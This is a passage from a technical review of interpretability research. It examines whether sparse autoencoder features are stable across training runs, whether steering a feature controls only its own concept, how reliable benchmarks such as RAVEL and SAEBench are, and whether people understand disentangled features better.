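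In two small artificial data sets, each pixel-based method recovered the factors perfectly when its conditions held and failed otherwise. Results on 3D Shapes were more modest. Leemann and colleagues correlated pairs of factors, trained four kinds of variational autoencoder, and measured DCI. The disjoint method gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its largest gain was from 0.50 to 0.64, and no method scored above 0.75. In a network trained only to classify 3D Shapes images, independent component analysis raised DCI from 0.29 to 0.65 when the factors were uncorrelated. When two factors were correlated, the disjoint method did best but reached only 0.39 to 0.44.

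They also applied the disjoint method to a network that classifies bird photographs from the CUB dataset. One direction it found ordered the photographs from black birds to white ones. This is easy to interpret, but there are no known factors to check it against.

The theorems make the assumptions explicit, which is useful even though real networks rarely meet them exactly. But the theorems require as many dimensions as factors, so they don't apply to a network in superposition.

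### Why sparsity does not settle the answer

Sparse autoencoders do allow more features than dimensions. In symbols, they approximate an encoding x by

x̂ = Dz + b

where z lists the strengths of the features, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. In its classic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

A larger λ makes the features sparser. The popular TopK version has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

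Sparsity excludes many solutions but can still leave several. Suppose that four features have directions in the same plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The encoding (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, each with strength 1, and also of the last two, each with strength 0.75. Both versions are exact and use two features, so the training objective of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favor either. The classic penalty is lower for the second version, because its total strength is 1.5 instead of 2, but the network may use the first.

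In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a more general version of this. Even if two training runs learn the same directions, they may differ in which features are active for a given input.

### How many features two runs share

In practice, different runs often learn different directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched features between runs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this twice, once for the directions that detect a feature and once for the directions in D that rebuild the encoding. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7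 in each.

Two autoencoders trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

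Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the feature, yet the matched feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but a single run evidently misses many features that people could understand.

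Agreement fell as the number of features grew, but rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the classic penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small autoencoders with that penalty had found that over 90% of features were shared. The 30% figure therefore does not apply to all sparse autoencoders, though Paulo and Belrose warn that larger ones seem to diverge. They attribute the disagreement to a training objective with many local optima, and conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up an encoding, not a complete list of what the model uses.

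*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that the disagreement between runs is less damaging than it looks. In a large comparison of models and autoencoder types, the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the encodings and preserve the model's predictions.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Runs can also consistently learn features that don't match the concepts people have in mind. In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on inputs where a more specific feature fires instead. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on the word "short".

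The training objective rewards this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and that a sample contains ten words starting with S, two of which are "short". If each concept has its own feature, all ten words activate the S feature and two also activate the "short" feature, for 12 activations with a total strength of 12. The autoencoder can instead point its "short" feature halfway between the two directions, activate it with a strength of 1.41, and leave the S feature off for those two words. This takes only 10 activations, with a total strength of 8 + 2 × 1.41 = 10.8, and still rebuilds every encoding exactly. The S feature then activates for every word in the sample that starts with S except "short".

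In feature splitting, the general feature disappears altogether. If every text about mathematics is about either algebra or geometry, the features for these branches can both include the direction for mathematics, which makes a separate "mathematics" feature unnecessary.

Jin and colleagues prove that both the classic penalty and TopK favour such merged features, provided that the merged features rebuild the encodings equally well. They can do so exactly only if the two concepts keep the same ratio of strengths, because a single direction can't represent a changing ratio. The proof explains why both methods favour merging, but not how often merging happens.

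Their remedy is an extra penalty on features with similar directions. For each feature, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across many inputs, and adds the results. In the example above, the penalty is √10 + √2 = 4.58 for separate features and √8 + √4 = 4.83 for merged ones, so it favours keeping them separate. The penalty works only if the general concept often occurs without the specific one. In their own autoencoders, the formal version of this condition held for 88.1% of the pairs with absorption.

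### Four conditions for runs to agree

Nelson and colleagues set out four conditions under which different runs should give nearly the same features:

1. The autoencoder rebuilds the encodings accurately.
2. The data sample the possible encodings densely enough. For every set of features that occurs together, the strengths must vary freely and not just along a few lines.
3. Features that are active in the same input, or in any two inputs taken together, point in sufficiently different directions.
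4. The features occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together.

The third condition has a precise form. For every such set of features and any strengths z, the length of the rebuilt vector must stay close to the length of z:

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

For two features, δ is the absolute value of the cosine between their directions. The four directions in the plane fail for any δ below 1 because nonzero strengths can cancel. Adding the first two with strength 1 and subtracting the last two with strength 0.75 gives zero.

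If two autoencoders meet all the conditions, their directions and strengths agree up to order and sign, and any remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean and found that the second condition was too weak. They strengthened it and repaired the proof.

They also tested three changes to the TopK autoencoder, adding them one after another. The first allows negative strengths, so that one feature can cover two opposite directions. The second penalises overlap between features, and the third replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its answer in several steps. On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, all three changes together raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.61 to almost 1. The results for Pythia-160M were different:

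| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Overlap between directions | Matching directions (average cosine) | Matching active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The last column is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each input activates 40 features, so a value of 0.40 means the runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31.

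Negative strengths clearly improved agreement, but the other two changes reduced it, even though they were meant to bring the autoencoder closer to meeting the conditions. The version with the lowest reconstruction error had the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training doesn't reliably find the best solution.

For real models, they measured only the reconstruction error and the overlap between directions. The error was not close to zero, leaving 15% to 18% of the squared length of the encodings unexplained for Pythia-160M and 19% to 24% for the image network DINOv2. The overlap score is an average over features, but the theorem requires a limit that holds for practically every combination. They argue that a failure of the second condition would be unusual, but they didn't test for it, and they didn't measure the variety of combinations. The theorem therefore can't yet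 guarantee agreement for any real language model.

The fourth condition also conflicts with ordinary hierarchies of concepts. A text about dogs is always about animals, so an autoencoder with accurate features for both would violate the condition.

### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) deals directly with such hierarchies. It assumes that every encoding is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large set, and that the features can be read back from the sum. If the features occur in all combinations with enough variation in strength, the set is essentially unique. Any smaller set that still describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts.

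Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". She can now use one word instead of two, but to describe a tree on its own she has to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so she might as well have had separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

They also prove that a sparse autoencoder that is too small to hold every atomic feature should still learn the most common ones, and more of them as it grows. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, quadrupling the size of the autoencoder only doubles the number it is sure to recover. But it leads to three predictions, which they tested with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into encodings for search and similar tasks:

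- Features of small autoencoders should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger sizes.
- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal component analysis.
- Large autoencoders should recover both general and specific features. On average, recovery was best at the two largest sizes for every level of three hierarchies, such as countries and cities.

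The third prediction gives a new explanation of splitting. Suppose that "pet", "dog" and "cat" are atomic features. An autoencoder with room for one feature learns "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn each separately. Words starting with "a" followed this pattern. With 512 features, one feature fired on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups, such as those starting with "ab" or "ap". With 2,048 features, the best general feature missed most words in three of the groups. With 131,072, a general feature fired on at least 93% of each group. This dip in coverage at the middle size disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could activate more features at once, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused much of the splitting.

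The two findings are compatible, although these results make sparse autoencoders look more stable than the 30% figure does. Paulo and Belrose compared all the features, many of them rare, in two large autoencoders, and the rarest were the least likely to reappear. Peng and colleagues mostly looked for the more common features of a small autoencoder among the many features of larger ones.

Their tests support the theory's consequences but don't confirm its central assumption that the encodings are exact sums of atomic features. Similar training methods could produce similar features for other reasons, such as a shared tendency to merge the same concepts. They also haven't tested the predictions on the internal layers of language models that generate text, which they name as a natural next step.

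### Hidden mixing in the strongest features

Even a stable feature may carry more than one concept. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang argue that the usual averages hide mixing because they count every feature equally, although a few features account for much of the activity. They examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders and ranked the features in each by dominance, a feature's average share of the total strength.

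One test of whether a feature has a single meaning used a language model to describe the feature from texts that activated it strongly. A language model then used the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but statistically significant overall, though not for two of the seven types of autoencoder. A broad feature may also be harder to describe than a narrow one even if it has only one meaning. However, Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in artificial data with known concepts, without using a language model as the judge.

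The most dominant quarter of features also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average. Some of these are cases of what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which several features have almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. An autoencoder might, for instance, have one colour feature for texts about women and another for other texts. Unlike absorption, where a general feature exists but has gaps, sharding may leave no general feature, only partial copies.

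They found a real example in an autoencoder for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". One fired 316 times and the other 57, but they fired together only 7 times. Their directions in D have a cosine of 0.74. Two training runs could learn this pair and match perfectly, yet neither would have a single feature for what "the" and the possessives have in common.

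## Whether a disentangled feature controls only its own concept

Increasing a feature's value can change several concepts in the output, even if the feature responds to only one concept and reappears in every training run. Disentanglement scores compare features with labelled inputs, so they measure how the input affects a feature. Which concepts a feature controls depends on how it affects the output through the rest of the network.

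Suppose that a feature S in a middle layer responds only to scientific topics, and a feature P only to a positive tone. The later layers use them to compute how scientific and how positive the output will be:

science score = 3 S + P

tone score = 2 S + 4 P

Both features are perfectly disentangled, but raising S by 1 raises the science score by 3 and the tone score by 2. A probe that reads S and P from the middle layer would not reveal the effect on tone, or show that the later layers use the features at all. Steering, which means changing a feature in a running network, tests whether the network uses the feature and what else the change affects.

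### Steering with four known concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement*, a December 2025 study led by Aaron Mueller, applied both kinds of test to the same features. The team used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is a positive science sentence. The team could also make two concepts occur together more often, for example by adding positive sentences to the science domain.

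Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the encodings. These were the classic type, the TopK type, a third that makes weaker assumptions about how a network lays out its concepts, and the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of sentences. They also tested autoencoders that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, and used probes as a supervised comparison.

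The probes matched the concepts best by MCC until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. On DCI, all the autoencoders scored high for disentanglement but low for completeness, because each concept was spread over many features. For most types of autoencoder, a probe needed about ten features per concept, and adding more helped little. With the classic type, the probe was still improving between 10 and 50 features. The high disentanglement scores may be inflated, since Joshi and colleagues found that having many more units than factors can by itself raise this score.

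For the steering test, the team picked the feature that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and ran the rest of the network. Probes on the final layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) The features raised the log-odds of their own concepts, but they also changed those of many unrelated ones. The team had expected any failures to come from features with too little effect on their own concept.

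### Independence and selectivity

Mueller and colleagues summarise the side effects in two scores. Let effect(i → j) be the change in the log-odds of concept value j when someone steers the feature for concept value i. Then

selectivity of feature i = |effect(i → i)| / Σj |effect(i → j)|

independence of concept i = |effect(i → i)| / Σj |effect(j → i)|

Selectivity is high if a feature has little effect on concepts other than its own. Independence is high if other features have little effect on that concept. The sums cover only values of other concepts. For "science", they leave out "news", "fantasy" and "other", which must become less likely when "science" becomes more likely.

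In the example above, S has a selectivity of 3/2 = 1.5, and P has 4/1 = 4. Science has an independence of 3/1 = 3, and positive tone has 4/2 = 2. The denominators leave out the target concept, so the scores can exceed 1. A selectivity of 1 means a feature changes its own concept as much as it changes all the others combined.

The table gives the average for each model, with the best single feature or concept in brackets. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

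| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Classic | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
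| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every average is below 1, and only five of the 24 best cases exceed it. A feature with a selectivity of 0.29 changes the other concepts, in total, about 3.4 times as much as its own. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently lower the scores, and for TopK on Gemma both rose.

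The scores depend on how many concepts are on the list, so they can't be compared between studies with different lists. If all 11 concept values enter the calculation, each denominator sums seven to nine changes, and a shift in tense counts twice, because "present" falls when "past" rises. With eight other values in the denominator, a selectivity of 0.29 would mean that each one changes, on average, 43% as much as the target, which is a smaller side effect than the total suggests but still far from selective control.

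### Why effects can add up and still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also asked whether features interfere with each other. They call two features disjoint if both act on separate parts of the encoding and their effects don't interact. To test this, they steered two features separately, added up the changes, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. They did this for science and for positive sentiment, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times a feature's highest value. The R² between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.98 to 1.00.

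In the example, the effects of S and P don't interact, but selectivity is still poor because S changes the tone. Raising S by 1 adds 2 to the tone score, raising P by 1 adds 4, and raising both by 1 adds exactly 6. If the effects interacted, the effect of S would depend on P. For instance, if the tone score also included the product S × P, raising both features from 0 to 1 would add 7.

Additivity is weaker evidence that features use separate parts of the encoding than the word "disjoint" suggests, because two exact copies of one feature would also pass the test in a linear network. The result is almost guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoder, which was trained on the final layer, where the probes are also applied. The autoencoder's output and the probe are both linear there, so the effects of two features have to add up.

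Additivity is still useful because it lets someone cancel a side effect. Raising S by 2 and lowering P by 1 raises the science score by 5 and leaves the tone score unchanged. But this works only if the effects are known in advance and stay the same from one text to the next.

The size of the side effects may not carry over to ordinary text, because a grammar with four categorical concepts produces much simpler language than people do, and both models are tiny by current standards. The failure of selective control is still informative, since simple sentences with exact labels should make such control easier. The experiment also measured the side effects with a linear probe, which can misread encodings unlike any it was trained on, so some of the measured effects may never reach the text. The team shows only a few samples of what the models wrote. In one, Gemma continued "Once upon a time"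 with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder after the team turned up a science feature.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

An earlier benchmark, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), judges control by the model's actual answers. It uses facts that the language model Llama2-7B can recall about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

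To test a feature for "continent", a researcher runs the model on a text about Tokyo and records the feature's value. She then gives the model a prompt about Paris, puts the Tokyo value into the feature, and lets the model continue. Asked for the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". Asked which language people in Paris speak, it should still answer "French". The benchmark has three scores:

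- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer switches to the other city's.
- **Isolation** is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes for which the answer stays the same.
- **Disentanglement** is the average of cause and isolation.

Unlike the DCI score, this "disentanglement" score describes what a feature does to the output. It can't exceed 1, whereas selectivity can. An edit that changed nothing would score about 50%, because all the other attributes would stay the same and the target would almost never switch.

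| Method | Cities and other entities not used in training (%) | Prompts not used in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole encoding | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The sparse autoencoder did slightly worse than making no change. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that make the swap work, and its multi-task version also trains them to leave the other attributes unchanged. The multi-task version did best, as expected, since it is trained for what the benchmark measures.

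Even the multi-task method could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and all five supervised methods failed on the same pairs. The multi-task method did separate language from continent. Huang and colleagues take the failures as evidence about how the model stores its knowledge. Country and language are also linked in the world, so a model that moved Paris to Japan but kept its people speaking French would not obviously be reasoning better. No similar link explains the failure to separate latitude from longitude.

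The autoencoder may have done poorly partly because of how the team chose its features. A linear classifier picked the features that best predicted the attribute, but a feature that predicts an attribute well does not necessarily control it.

### Features that detect and features that control

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how often one feature does both. They sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each, they listed the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if the model turned it straight into a prediction. They then computed two scores:

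- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on the list.
- The output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when someone strongly amplifies the feature while the model reads "In my experience,".

Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in between scored low on both. One feature in layer 8, which fires on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82. Turning it up slightly did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair.

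Few features scored high on both measures, but this does not show that few features both detect and control a concept. The input score measures whether a feature fires on the same words that it promotes. A feature in a late layer that fires on a description of someone's head and promotes the next word, "hair", would get an input score of 0 although it detects something relevant.

Selecting features by output score improves steering. The AxBench benchmark rates steered text from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are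 not the best ones for steering it.

Better feature selection does not prevent side effects. In a further test, Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe instead of their correlation with the concept. Steering these features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

### One feature, many contexts

We can predict or cancel a feature's side effects only if the feature does the same thing each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) by removing one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts. For each context, they recorded how the removal changed the model's scores for all possible next tokens, then compared the patterns of change.

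The study covered two kinds of feature. "Value-like" features are tied to stored facts and come from RAVEL's test for a city's country. "Pointer-like" features are active when the model copies a word from the prompt, applies a rule stated there, or does something similar. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data changed the scores in one consistent direction, as did three of the 239 pointer-like features. About 19% of the value-like features showed some simpler pattern, usually one with several directions.

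Removing nine of the pointer-like features together still cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine comparable features left it at 94% on average. The effects of pointer-like features can also vary without any mixing of concepts, since a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The variation is a more serious problem for factual features, because a side effect measured in one text may not occur in the next. The study covers one layer of one small model, and its strict categories left many features unlabeled.

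In RAVEL's tests of sparse autoencoders, the selection procedure kept between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features to transfer the attribute "country", depending on the autoencoder. A good RAVEL score for so large a set is weak evidence about whether any one feature controls only the country.

### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

Researchers use a standard set of tests called SAEBench to compare sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked six SAEBench scores by scoring the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds, tracking the scores during training, and using artificial encodings with 16,384 known features.

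Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the score closest to selectivity, did badly. It removes the features most important for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this harms the probe for that class than the probes for other classes. With 50 features removed, five runs on the same autoencoder gave an average of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021, almost a quarter of the average. TPP also fell as training went on. At the usual setting of ten features, its correlation with how well the autoencoder had recovered the known features was −0.03.

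A related score, spurious correlation removal (SCR), measures how well removing features stops a probe from relying on a misleading cue. A perfect autoencoder, built from the known features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either score.

RAVEL's combined score was more repeatable, varying by only 0.2% between runs, although its cause score varied by 2.8%. Because the combined score is an average, isolation must have fallen in the runs where cause rose. The average can therefore stay steady while the balance shifts between changing the target and leaving everything else unchanged, so papers should report both scores. RAVEL needs a real language model that answers questions, so it can't be checked against the artificial encodings, and nobody has confirmed that a higher score means features closer to the true ones.

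Independence and selectivity would need the same checks before anyone used them to rank autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues' main finding depends less on small differences, because the averages were low in both models and for all three types of autoencoder in their table.

### Is steering to blame?

Side effects from steering a feature do not prove that the feature is mixed with other concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible reasons for poor steering. The direction may be entangled with other concepts, steering may move the encoding outside the range that later layers learned to handle, or the right strength may vary between inputs.

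The selectivity results can fairly be questioned because the published scores cover only one strength, five times a feature's highest value, which is far outside anything the network normally processes. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that erase concepts by multiplying features by a negative number. At a typical setting, between 45% and 100% of the edited encodings had abnormal lengths, which the study it describes attributes to this form of control rather than a failure to find the concept. Testing a single strength can also mislead because, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports, a concept's measured presence sometimes dips before it rises as the strength increases.

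*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including ordinary prompts, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intervention. Interventions trained for the task usually did less damage for the same effect than directions computed from averages or taken from autoencoders. None of the steering methods beat prompting on the target concept without causing more side effects.

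Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. Some weak pushes improved unrelated abilities, and Yang and colleagues found that pushing the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement. If the effects came only from disturbing the network, pushes in both directions should have done harm.

The best evidence comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered about 50 behaviours, such as conciseness and thoroughness, in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and had another model rate the results for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Within the range of strengths that kept the text coherent for each steered behaviour, between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects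 depend on the direction of steering and not just its strength.

Many of these side effects may be legitimate. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or terser in many ways at once. A more concise answer almost has to explain less. But some effects were harder to justify. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

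Such asymmetry shows that the overlap between two directions can't fully explain side effects, because overlap is the same both ways. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating how a push changes as it passes through the next four or five layers. For the largest predicted effects, they correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. Later layers therefore contribute to side effects, as in the example with S and P. The results of Hoang and colleagues also support this, because removing a feature always changes the encoding along the same direction, so only later calculations can make the effect vary.

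However, later layers can't explain the low selectivity of the sparse shift autoencoder. Its features and the probes are in the same layer, so little or no computation happens between them that could give a clean feature side effects. Either the autoencoder's directions mix concepts, or the probes are inaccurate when features are pushed this strongly.

For someone who only wants to read an encoding, a side effect that arises in later layers is not a fault of the feature. It matters more to the radiologist who edits the bone-spur unit, because even a clean unit and a high disentanglement score don't let her predict how her edit will change the grade. She would have to test the edit at the strength she intends to use, on x-rays like the one she is reading.

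## Whether people understand disentangled features better

To benefit from a bone-spur unit, the radiologist has to recognise what it stands for, predict how it will respond, and use it to grade knees more accurately. Researchers call all of these abilities "interpretability", but a person can have one without the others. For example, someone can correctly name encoder C's first unit "colour" and still fail to predict its value for the next ball. Whitney defines interpretability as a person's ability to predict how a change in the picture would change the encoding, and vice versa.

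### Matching a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people one slider for each unit of an encoding. Moving a slider immediately changed the picture the decoder produced. Participants tried to match a target picture by adjusting the sliders, and could skip a target after 30 seconds. On artificial data, a match meant 90% agreement. The team recorded how many targets people matched, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders, how large the error was along the way, and how difficult they found the task.

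Two of the data sets, *dSprites* and Sinelines, were artificial and had five factors each. Sinelines consists of curves, each the sum of a sine wave and a straight line. Thirty crowd workers, 15 per data set, tried three encodings. One came from an ordinary autoencoder, trained only to rebuild its input, and another from a variational autoencoder. In the third, the sliders were the true factors. Another 105 workers matched handwritten digits, with 15 people for each of seven models. The team also listened to 13 students think aloud as they worked.

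The table covers the encodings with five units, or six for the model trained with digit labels. Difficulty runs from 1 to 7.

| Data | Encoding | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched (%) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dSprites* | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15 | 6.9 |
| *dSprites* | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51 | 6.2 |
| *dSprites* | True factors | 1.00 | 75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34 | 5.9 |
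| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83 | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | unknown | 38 | 5.6 |
| Digits | Variational autoencoder | unknown | 40 | 5.9 |
| Digits | Same, with a penalty on dependence between units | unknown | 62 | 5.0 |
| Digits | Same, also trained with digit labels | unknown | 73 | 3.4 |

People did much better when the sliders were the true factors. One student described all five *dSprites* sliders correctly on the first target. With the variational autoencoder, two sliders that moved the shape diagonally confused the same student.

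But the true factors, such as size and position, are also familiar to everyone, so the artificial data can't show whether disentanglement helps when the factors are unfamiliar. With the best digit model, people could simply choose the digit, because the model had learned from digit labels. The closest test of disentanglement without labels is the rise from 40% to 62% after the team added a penalty on dependence between units. A t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence in a study with 435 tests.

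The advantage of the best digit model may be larger than it looks, because Ross and colleagues counted only workers who matched at least one of the seven digit targets. For the ten-unit versions, they kept 88% of workers who used the model trained with labels, but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder.

The other 60 workers in the study of artificial data took a more conventional test, in which they looked at example pictures and guessed whether a hidden unit's value was low, medium or high. In one version, which used Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The students said they compared the pictures without working out what the unit meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge this way, because a shape looks almost the same at the lowest and highest angles. So people can pass a prediction test without understanding the unit,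 or fail it even when the unit represents a single factor.

### Recognising what a feature responds to

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in a popular test for image networks. Participants see pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it strongly. The team replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another, probably by ruling out the wrong picture. An earlier study had rated the first network as easier to interpret than the second, and correcting for these baseline scores reversed the order.

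In the new test, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a sparse autoencoder feature, with heatmaps showing where it fired, and an artificial picture made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new picture, and others described the feature in words. Neither task required them to rule out a wrong picture. The analysis covers 377 people and features from six networks.

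Participants' clicks scored 86 for the larger of two networks trained on named categories, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their clicks scored between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose foundation models of about the same size. Participants' descriptions also agreed less for the foundation models. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement.

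All the features in this study came from sparse autoencoders, so it can't show whether such features are easier to understand than neurons. The same group compared neurons with extracted directions in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), using a test similar to the older one. They found that judging networks by their neurons can hide differences between the networks, because superposition affects some more than others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which includes a user study, reports that neurons in the image network AlexNet are harder to interpret than principal components. This result favours directions over neurons, but not disentangled directions in particular, since principal components often don't match any factor.

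*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces an automatic score for how similar the pictures that activate a feature are. Sparse autoencoder features score far higher than neurons. When 71 people judged which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one concept, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 94% for pairs with very different scores but only 56% for pairs with similar scores. This is indirect evidence about understanding, because participants only compared sets of pictures and did not have to name a feature or predict anything.

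*DisParQ* (2026) tested whether people could predict which part of a new picture would match a visual concept that a model had learned. Its 120 participants saw the concept and chose one of four regions or "none of the above". They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ's concepts, compared with 60% and 52% with those of two rival methods and at most 25% for guessing.

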